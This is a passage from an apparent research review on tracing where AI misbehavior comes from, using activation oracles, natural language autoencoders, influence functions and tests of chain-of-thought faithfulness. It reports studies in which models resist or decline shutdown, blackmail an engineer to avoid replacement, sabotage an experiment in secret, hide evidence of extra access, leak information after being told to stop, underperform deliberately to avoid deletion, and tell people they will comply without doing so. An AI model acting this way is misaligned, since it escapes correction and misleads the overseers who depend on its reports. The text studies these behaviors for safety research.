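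In another test, models learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the prompt gave only a name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered questions such as "What is this person's favorite food?" about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did 35% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

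Agreement between repeated answers helps filter out guesses. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report 46.6% accuracy on the Taboo task without filtering. When they asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained, or about 18 correct answers and one wrong one per 100 items. But filtering can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. If the oracle associates any talk of switching off an AI with science fiction, all ten answers could name the same film even though the email agent never used it.

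*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task. When the researcher could list the possible answers, scoring each one directly worked best. Without a list, agreement among 20 sampled answers gave the best-calibrated estimate. An oracle can therefore also be used as a closed-list method, with the same problem if the true source is missing from the list.

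Another difficulty is *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and then answers as any reader of that text would. Someone who read the IT manager's note might well say that it sounds like a film about a computer, and an oracle that had reconstructed the note could give the same answer without detecting anything about the agent's reasoning. Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training on questions about what a model writes next in its reasoning. They chose questions meant to be hard to answer from the earlier text alone.

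So far, oracles have recovered words, instructions and facts, not just a topic. None of these tests required an oracle to name a familiar case or match its parts to those of a new one.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can suggest its own answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a model to describe activations without being asked anything specific. A *natural language autoencoder* has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the text. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

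error = ‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

To keep the text readable, the researchers first train both parts on summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoders account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

Such descriptions can reveal a frame that nobody was looking for. In one case study, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. Descriptions of the activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. They suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

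Another case study closely resembles the email agent. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

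To measure this frame more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also counted as test-aware. In both, the user was designing evaluations, so the descriptions referred to tests because they were the topic, not because the model was treating the session as a test.

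The measure also changed in the expected directions. It rose in all six evaluations when the researchers steered the model toward a direction that represents being tested, and fell when they steered it away. When Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in each one. Rewriting the prompts controls for style better than a random direction does, because the wording changes while the task stays the same. But the measure has no natural scale, and it can miss relevant responses. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the model's own remarks did, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

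Anthropic now uses these descriptions when it examines models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives two examples. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations characterized the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection.

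### How often the descriptions are wrong

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each autoencoder description into claims and compared them with the text the open model had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart is the stage name of the singer Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was about someone's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell instead.

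Those percentages overstate the problem for someone looking for an unstated source, because the judge would also mark a correct description as unsupported. If the email agent was reasoning from a film, nothing in the IT manager's note would support a description that said so. Researchers can't check claims about how the model interprets the text the way they can check claims about the text itself.

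Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. General themes help detect a frame, but identifying a source, such as a particular film about rebellious machines, depends on the less reliable details. A verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it has learned about the same films. If an activation encoded only "AI" and "shutdown", the verbalizer could add the rebellious machine from its own training.

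More training doesn't solve this. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. A false detail can still help the reconstructor if it points in roughly the right direction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an autoencoder that researchers deliberately started from implausible descriptions. A judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible after training, compared with 7.6% for one with a normal start. According to the paper, this suggests that rewarding reconstruction does not remove false explanations. The paper also notes that a description with many false claims can still help a reader choose between two accounts if it is right about the points on which they differ.

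Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by adding a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. Using the same reward throughout training made the descriptions vaguer. They also tested whether descriptions reveal unstated facts, such as the period in which a book was written. Qwen3-8B usually named the period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the passage, which suggests that its activations held information it could not otherwise report. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so for a frame like "the 19th century", giving the text to a stronger model may work as well as reading a weaker model's activations.

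One of Lek and colleagues' tests comes close to checking for matched parts. They compare the description of a text with that of a very similar text that has a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only lending and a book fits both equally well. A judge gave the correct answer a probability roughly 3 to 11 times as high with the right description as with the similar text's. The descriptions therefore contained more than the topic, but the tasks behind these figures covered properties such as sentiment, tense and the presence of a name, so they don't show that descriptions reliably preserve who did what to whom.

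The IT manager's note and its role-reversed version would make a good pair for such a test. The first description would have to compare the agent to someone leaving a job, and the second to someone starting one. Saying only which system replaces which wouldn't be enough, because the notes already state that.

### Models that are easy to read

Many of these tools' successes involve models that researchers fine-tuned to have one unusual property, and such models may be easier to read than others. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes this problem. If narrow fine-tuning changes a model's activations even on unrelated prompts, a tool can detect the training topic without identifying anything the model uses in its current task.

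Researchers can reduce these traces by mixing ordinary conversations into the fine-tuning data. In *Activation Oracles*, ordinary chat made up 90% of the data for the Taboo models and 50% for the models fine-tuned on risky advice. An investigator using the oracle's descriptions of the risky-advice models averaged 2 out of 5. A score of 2 meant identifying the subject of the training data, such as risky finance, but not that something was wrong with the model. Higher scores may not have been possible, because most of these models no longer misbehaved outside that subject.

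The more recent *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring behaviors instead of planted properties. It collected surprising responses to realistic prompts and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. In one example, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The model described the function's range wrongly in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". One interpretation is that the original names made the model treat the code as a familiar function that picks a number between two limits, which this one doesn't do. That would be a small natural case of reasoning from the wrong source.

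The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behavior. It saw the original prompt and response, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions for either model studied, and the result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the predictor. The tools sometimes revealed something useful, such as a memorized association, but at other times misled the predictor.

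The tools' output almost always described both the feature of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but not the link between them. The autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change a behavior. If such a tool were applied to the email agent, its output might well mention both a rebellious machine and a plan to copy files to another server without indicating whether the two were related.

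## Tracing the source to training texts

The email agent learned in training about whatever familiar case it reasons from, so researchers can also look for the source in the training data. They can estimate which texts contributed most to an answer, or they can change the texts, train a model on the new collection and see whether it behaves differently. Both approaches provide evidence about where a behavior came from, but the behavior may not involve analogy at all.

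### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out whether a film script made the agent stall would be to train the agent again without the script. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of texts, so an influence function estimates the effect from the finished model:

influence of text *z* = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the log-probability of the agent's answer. L is the loss on text *z*, which is high when the model predicts the text badly. The gradient ∇ of a quantity lists how fast it changes as each weight increases. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the direction −∇L, and the formula estimates how much that push would raise f. The Hessian H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks any push that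 would worsen the model's predictions on other texts.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Increasing the first by one unit adds 2 to f, increasing the second adds 1, and the loss curves four times as sharply along the first weight as along the second. With these invented numbers, the Hessian changes which of two texts ranks first:

| Text | Push on the two weights | Score without the Hessian | Score with the Hessian |
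|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6 | 6/4 + 0 = 1.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 | 2/4 + 2 = 2.5 |

For 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have more than 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and replaces each layer's share of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its share would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 2 million in total. The researchers combine the inverse with the gradient of f once per question, then multiply the result by the gradient of each candidate text. Computing the candidate texts' gradients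 still takes the most computation, so they could search only a fraction of the training data.

The estimate also differs from the result of retraining. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely try to train large models that far. Grosse and colleagues explain that the method instead approximates how the finished model would change if it were trained a little more on a text while staying close to its current weights and outputs. If texts about handovers helped build an abstract schema early in training, the estimate could miss their contribution.

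### Hal and the assistant that declined to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues studied an early Anthropic assistant that a user had told about the end of an experiment. Asked whether it consented to being shut down, the assistant declined and said that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers then looked for influential texts in the pretraining data of a 52-billion-parameter model and a much smaller one with 810 million parameters. They did the same for two other answers in which the assistant sounded like a dangerous AI:

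| Assistant's answer | Highly ranked texts, 810 million parameters | Highly ranked texts, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Declines to be shut down | Anglican bishops in the American colonies; a crisis in an Israeli coalition | The computer Hal talking to a departing crew; a man dying of thirst in a desert |
| Plans to make paperclips and defend the factory | The word "paper" repeated over and over | An essay on AI that hides its abilities to protect itself |
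| Wants to become superintelligent and gather resources | A page about servers for the game Minecraft | An article on machines that disable their own off switches |

The texts for the smaller model mostly shared short phrases with the answer. The passages on bishops and coalition politics, for example, contain wording close to "continue existing". The texts for the larger model shared a theme with the answer but few words. Another result suggests that the larger model's influences depend less on vocabulary. When Grosse and colleagues translated the shutdown exchange into other languages, the influential English texts had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model but had more influence in larger models.

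The Hal passage comes from one of Arthur C. Clarke's *Space Odyssey* novels. The crew is about to leave Hal's ship, and one member keeps a hand near the cutoff switch. Hal is sorry that they can't stay and asks why. The assistant could correspond to Hal and the user to the crew, but nobody in the passage asks Hal for consent, and Hal does not refuse anything. The story of the man in the desert is an even worse match, since it has no machine and no one who wants to switch anything off. These texts and the answer all express a wish to go on living or to keep company, which a model could learn without matching any roles.

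Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating behavior described in its training data at a fairly abstract level. They found no near-copies of its sentences, and no single text dominated the rankings. They consider this only weak evidence against sophisticated planning, because the influence of a planning ability could be spread thinly across many texts. They also computed influences only on the pretrained models, although the assistant had been fine-tuned as well.

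### What the highly ranked texts share with the answer

Grosse and colleagues could not check which texts the shutdown answer depended on. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) created a case where the relevant texts were known. They trained one small model on data that included sentences with a particular property, and another on the same data without those sentences. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

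The results depended heavily on the property. For grammatical patterns like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the best method's top ten sentences were relevant. For patterns like "The boy hurt himself", only 30% were, while ordinary keyword search scored 100%. No attribution method exceeded 35% for facts, such as Paris being the capital of France.

In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these ranked highly because they scaled all the gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Between 4% and 9% of the sentences stated the same relation about something else, such as one about the capital of Germany. Only these resemble the source of an analogy in Gentner's sense,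 because they share a relation with the question but not its objects.

The model had learned a more general pattern from other influential sentences. "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model with "The boy hurt himself", because both contain a male pronoun that refers back to the boy. Thousands of polite business letters might similarly raise the probability of the email agent's notes to its successor, even if none of them contains a handover.

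Sindlinger and colleagues reduced this problem by taking each sentence's influence on the right answer and subtracting its influence on a nearly identical wrong one. A researcher could do the same for the email agent by comparing influence on "I will brief the new system" with influence on "I will lock out the new system". Texts that only help the model write English emails should raise both scores about equally, so their influence should mostly cancel out.

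A source could also have a low score if the agent relies on an abstract schema, because thousands of texts about handovers may each have contributed very little. Word order can also lower a source's score. Grosse and colleagues tested invented sentences about Zorald Pfaff, the first president of a fictional republic. Sentences that put the office before the name strongly influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff". When the name came first, the influence fell to about that of the name alone.

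Those sentences were never in the training data, so researchers can also calculate the influence of texts they write themselves. They could write one story in which a departing employee briefs a successor, and another, using as many of the same words as possible, in which the successor briefs the departing employee. If the first story raised the probability of the agent's notes much more than the second, the agent's answer would seem to depend on who briefs whom. The researchers would need several versions of each story to separate this effect from the sensitivity to word order.

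### Checking attribution by retraining

The clearest recent success comes from fine-tuning, which takes little enough compute that researchers can check influence estimates by retraining. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence on this behavior, removed a fifth of the examples and repeated the fine-tuning 12 times with different random seeds and data orders. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth made little difference.

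The scores therefore predicted real effects, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes. A researcher who wants to know where the email agent's behavior came from would have to examine that agent rather than rely on results from a smaller model. EK-FAC worked only slightly better than comparing gradients without a Hessian, but in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests on pretraining data, leaving out the Hessian consistently gave the worst results.

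Attribution is less reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), a small model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" because some early responses containing "QZXBT" had earned extra reward. Ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, found the rewarded responses more than four times as often as chance and, in two of three training runs, did at least as well as the best attribution method. The scores for individual responses were also unstable. In one run, an apparently positive result disappeared when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same model. The gradient for the word "QZXBT" itself was more consistent. It pointed toward the behavior in all three runs, as long as the comparison used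 the word in the context where the model normally produced it.

Other researchers trace training examples to a model's internal features instead of its answers. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) fitted a simple formula that uses 75 sparse autoencoder features to predict when Llama-3.2-3B refuses a request. They then estimated how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. The formula was only 63.9% accurate on a balanced set of harmful requests, where guessing would give 50%. But fine-tuning again without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over using all the examples.

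A researcher could combine this idea with the detectors from the previous section by asking which texts most influence the agent's "rebellious machine" direction. These would probably be texts about rebellious machines, whether or not the agent used that direction in its decision. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using only one type of attribution method can give an incomplete view of what influenced a model.

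### Training models on different texts about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* avoids these approximations by training four models from scratch on different texts, each for about 550 billion tokens. The first trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that matched a list of terms related to AI or to hostile nonhuman minds such as Hal, about 9% of the pretraining data. The third and fourth trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in the third model's data and well in the fourth's.

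The researchers then described high-stakes situations and asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action. They had based some of the situations on articles and others on textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the situations from articles, so the textbook questions tested whether the effects would spread:

| Texts about AI in training | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
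|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing texts from the training data gives the most direct evidence that existing writing about AI contributes to bad choices. It doesn't show that fiction is responsible, because the removed texts also included news and technical articles. The model trained on the remaining texts may also have learned less about how AI systems are supposed to behave and relied more on norms for people.

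With two options per question, a model choosing at random would pick the bad action 50% of the time. The rates of 45% and 51% are close to that, so they don't show a strong preference for bad actions. The documents about good behavior had a much clearer effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The documents about bad behavior had no effect on the answers to those questions.

All four models then went through the same further training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on documents about good behavior made bad choices on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on documents about bad behavior also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may have made that behavior easier for later training to target. In some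 cases, however, adding documents about bad behavior later in pretraining did produce a lasting increase in bad choices.

The added documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the article questions, so a model could apply them almost literally. It could learn that AI assistants make a certain choice without comparing two different kinds of situation. The models were also too weak to act as agents, so the study could not test them in a situation like the email agent's.

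### The blackmail tests

Anthropic's blackmail test, the one with Kyle's affair, comes much closer. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a fictional company, Summit Bridge, where an AI monitors its email. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being shut down, and models from other companies also used blackmail.

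Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. Other parts of its training, such as practice on difficult tasks, might have generalized badly. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favor the last explanation. Nearly all of the safety training at the time consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the AI at Summit Bridge can send emails on its own. They believe that Claude therefore continued the dramatic story in the prompt by doing what an AI character would be likely to do, and that it had learned what to expect of AI characters mainly from science fiction.

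In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved less often when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name chosen at random, although the rate was still quite high under its own name. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behavior to a character called Claude. The result is weaker evidence about what guides the model when that character is absent, because a film villain, a ruthless employee and a general habit of pursuing the assigned goal would all be less restrained than Claude.

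The researchers also trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI characters who behave well. They then trained it on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large, carefully made collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly.

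This result fits the persona selection model, because good stories would change the range of characters that later training can select from. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which qualities of the stories mattered. They wrote many of the stories to show good mental health, but any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

### Does fiction explain the blackmail?

Stories about good AI could reduce blackmail whether the habit came from science fiction, crime novels or goal-directed training, so a reduction would not identify the source. The documents also explained Claude's values at length, and may have taught the model that blackmail is wrong rather than replacing a fictional source.

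Another of Anthropic's remedies shows that we can learn little about the cause of misbehavior from what reduces it. Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. None of them contained an AI character fighting for survival. Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests had cut the average rate of misbehavior, across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, from 22% to about 1%. Training on 3 million tokens of the advice conversations reduced it by as much. Anyone who concludes from the success of training on good stories that bad stories caused the blackmail could conclude just as well from this result that bad advice caused it.

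Kutasov and colleagues argue against their first two explanations because reinforcement learning did not undo the benefits of the documents and also improved the model that had not received them. But that experiment used only harmlessness training tasks, which they chose as the most likely to reduce misbehavior, so it doesn't test whether practice on difficult tasks in Claude 4's original training had encouraged a ruthless pursuit of goals.

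The published sample of reasoning from a model that chose blackmail is at least compatible with that alternative. The model reasons that its main goal is to serve American interests, that being switched off would prevent this, and that the affair gives it leverage. It doesn't mention a story. This is weak evidence, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it, and because a character in a thriller would also be likely to talk about goals and leverage.

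The model might also have recognized a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility in a newer scenario, where an AI agent at a research laboratory objects to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that it might be under evaluation, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. These samples are too small to show whether the two rates differ, and Gemini may have suspected a test in the other 8 runs without mentioning it.

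Some of the newer failures resemble the familiar case of a human whistleblower more than that of a rebellious machine. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-5.5 discovered that a company founder was misleading investors. In one run, it passed information to a lawyer and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. If models draw on stories about people as readily as on stories about AI, removing robot fiction from the training data might do little to prevent unauthorized actions like these.

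Even among texts about AI, fiction may not be the main influence. For two of the three answers that Grosse and colleagues studied, the texts that most influenced the larger model were almost entirely articles about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic attributed the blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a description that covers essays by safety researchers as well as novels.

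To separate these explanations, researchers could train otherwise identical models, each without one kind of text (robot fiction, articles about AI risk, or crime stories), and run the blackmail test on each. The models would have to be much more capable than those in *Alignment Pretraining*, whose training runs already took about 20,000 hours each on an advanced chip.

A cheaper experiment would use odd habits as markers, as *Story Imprinting* did. Researchers could train a new model on stories in which rebellious machines always number their messages, and stories in which departing employees always sign off with the time. If the email agent then read the IT manager's note and sent numbered threats, the threats would probably come from the machine stories. The researchers would need to swap the two habits in a second model, in case threats tend to come in numbered lists anyway. The experiment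 couldn't show which texts led Claude Opus 4 to blackmail Kyle, because nobody had marked the stories in that model's training data.

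## Testing whether a stated or detected source drives the answer

The easiest evidence to collect about the email agent's source is any comparison in its own reasoning. If that reasoning includes "this is like handing over to a colleague", a researcher can identify the stated source without examining any activations.

Models tend to draw such comparisons from a narrow range of subjects. In *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for ten analogies for each sentence taken from three collections of stories and metaphors. Even when the prompt asked for distinct and creative analogies, a model's ten answers covered only about two subject areas on average. For a sentence beginning "Don't judge a person", the most common comparisons were to books and quiet rivers. Grok 4.5 had the most variety, averaging 3.5 areas. Some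 models' analogies also overlapped heavily with those of other models. If most models would compare any replacement to a relay race, the email agent's mention of a relay race is weak evidence of how it decided what to do.

Software can collect these comparisons automatically. In *Not all ANIMALs are equal*, Otmakhova, Guida and Frermann (2026) trained a small language model to assign each metaphor to one of 99 source domains, such as water, animals or war. It classified 83.8% of held-out examples correctly, and 88% of those in a sample of climate news. Its average score across domains, which counts rare domains as much as common ones, was lower on the news sample (0.64) than on the held-out examples (0.76). Claude Sonnet 4.0 and Gemini 2.5, prompted with the same list, were each right 52.8% of the time, though newer models may do better.

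A domain label doesn't determine which conclusions a metaphor supports. Otmakhova and colleagues give the example of immigrants who "flood" a country and "waves" of immigrants who enrich it. Both metaphors come from water, but only the flood suggests something that should be stopped. The classifier also labels the words in the text, regardless of what the writer was thinking.

### When a stated analogy is decoration

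A model may add a comparison to a familiar case after choosing an action. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. The prompt can shape the written reasoning, which then determines the answer, or the model can answer directly from the prompt and use the reasoning only to justify the answer. On the direct route, the email agent might write notes for its successor from a general habit of being helpful, and mention a staff handover because it sounds like a good explanation.

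Conversely, a source can influence a decision without appearing in the explanation. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a report on crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. People who read the beast version were more likely to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read the virus version were more likely to propose social reform. But when asked to pick out the most influential part of the report, participants usually chose the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. Only around 5% chose the metaphor, according to *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. Later experiments by other researchers did not always find that the metaphor changed people's proposals.

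Language models also leave influences on their answers out of their stated reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) added hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions and selected 40 cases where the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the beginning of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices in the reasoning. For example, models given the hint wrote "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, 30% less often. A familiar case could affect the email agent's reasoning in the same gradual way.

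Macar and colleagues also studied the blackmail test with Kyle's affair, using four open models. They took reasoning that had led to blackmail, cut it off before a chosen sentence, and had the model continue from there 100 times. If the same idea reappeared later, they cut again at that point, repeating this until it no longer appeared. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or any of the alternatives. Removing sentences that planned the threat had a larger effect. *Stating* a wish to survive therefore had little effect on the choice, but the wish itself could still have influenced it without being stated, as the hints did.

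The same procedure would work on a stated analogy. A researcher could remove "this is like a handover" from the agent's reasoning, keep it from returning, and see whether the agent still writes its notes. The model should generate the replacement text. Handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues inserted to discourage blackmail usually had almost no effect, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated in that context sometimes eliminated it.

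Models form some decisions before they start writing their reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes on a model's activations before it had written any reasoning, and could sometimes predict whether it would use a tool. Steering the activations along the probe's direction reversed between 7% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. However, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that such probes may detect concepts that lead to an answer, such as plausibility, rather than the answer itself.

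The timing also varies with the task. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) measures how far a model's activations run ahead of its written reasoning. For DeepSeek's R1, the gap was 0.417 on general-knowledge questions and 0.012 on very hard science questions. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe for a model's decision did little better than a text-only classifier until three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but was nearly perfect at the end. The email agent's situation is unfamiliar, so its reasoning may matter more than on an easy question, but nobody has measured this.

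*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an evaluation of 12 open models in which the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method predicted this share better than model size did.

### Reasons to read it anyway

Written reasoning can help a forecaster even if it is an incomplete account of the cause. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates these questions. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect dangerous behavior. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) defines the benefit as a difference:

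uplift = monitor's accuracy with the reasoning − monitor's accuracy with the prompt alone

If a monitor predicted sabotage correctly 68% of the time from the IT manager's note and 75% of the time after also reading the agent's reasoning, the uplift would be 7 percentage points. Seeing only what a model does can be a poor substitute for reading its reasoning. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times, monitors did much worse when they saw only the final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to complete the task.

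Stated reasons sometimes change in step with their likely causes. In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models scenarios in which an agent must make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown. The agent resisted and cited its own fate in 10% of runs when it faced permanent deletion, but in only 3% when it faced restriction. It resisted and cited its task in 12% of runs in both cases. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent produced the reverse pattern, roughly halving the resistance that cited the task.

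An agent's statements to people are less reliable. When agents resisted, their statements matched their actions in only 43% of runs. In 35% of these runs, the agent said it would take the requested step but never did. Zhang and colleagues could also read the private reasoning of one model, gpt-oss-120b. In 35 of the runs where it resisted, its reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human this in only 17 of them.

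### Rewriting the note

*Position* (2026) describes checking a model's written reasoning by changing the factor presented as decisive and seeing whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. If the email agent writes notes "because my successor will need them", it should stop writing them when it will have no successor. Researchers can also test a source the agent never mentions by changing the features that the source's influence would depend on.

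One test changes the setting and wording but keeps the relations between those involved. The email agent becomes a loans assistant at a library, the IT manager becomes the head librarian, and the note avoids words such as "system" and "switch off". The head librarian still ends the loans assistant's role, and a newer assistant still replaces it. If the loans assistant briefs its replacement as the email agent did, the particular words in the original note can't explain the briefing.

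A change in behavior is harder to interpret, because models can react strongly to wording alone. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent versions. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other. Researchers would need several rewrites of each note, plus rewrites of routine emails to measure how much the agent's behavior normally varies. A new setting could also lead the agent to draw on a different source.

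The reverse test changes one relation but keeps the surface details the same. In the role-reversed note, for example, the agent is the newer system. The agent's behavior should change if it maps the situation onto a handover, but not if it relies on a direct association.

If nothing changes, the agent may have missed the reversal. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that rewording moral scenarios to change their meaning hardly affected the ratings of some older models. For example, these models judged it unethical to set traps for either cats or rats. Researchers should therefore ask the agent, in a separate run, which system will replace which.

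If the behavior does change, it may be because the agent's interests have changed. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a short knowledge test. Agents deliberately answered wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence. An agent doesn't need an analogy to avoid deletion, and an email agent that no longer faces replacement has no obvious reason to sabotage anything, whether or not it was reasoning from a film. A better sign of a mapping would be a *new* action that fits the agent's new role. In the film, the older machine attacks the safer model, so an agent reasoning from the film should be wary of the older system when placed in the safer model's position.

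### Conclusions that only one source suggests

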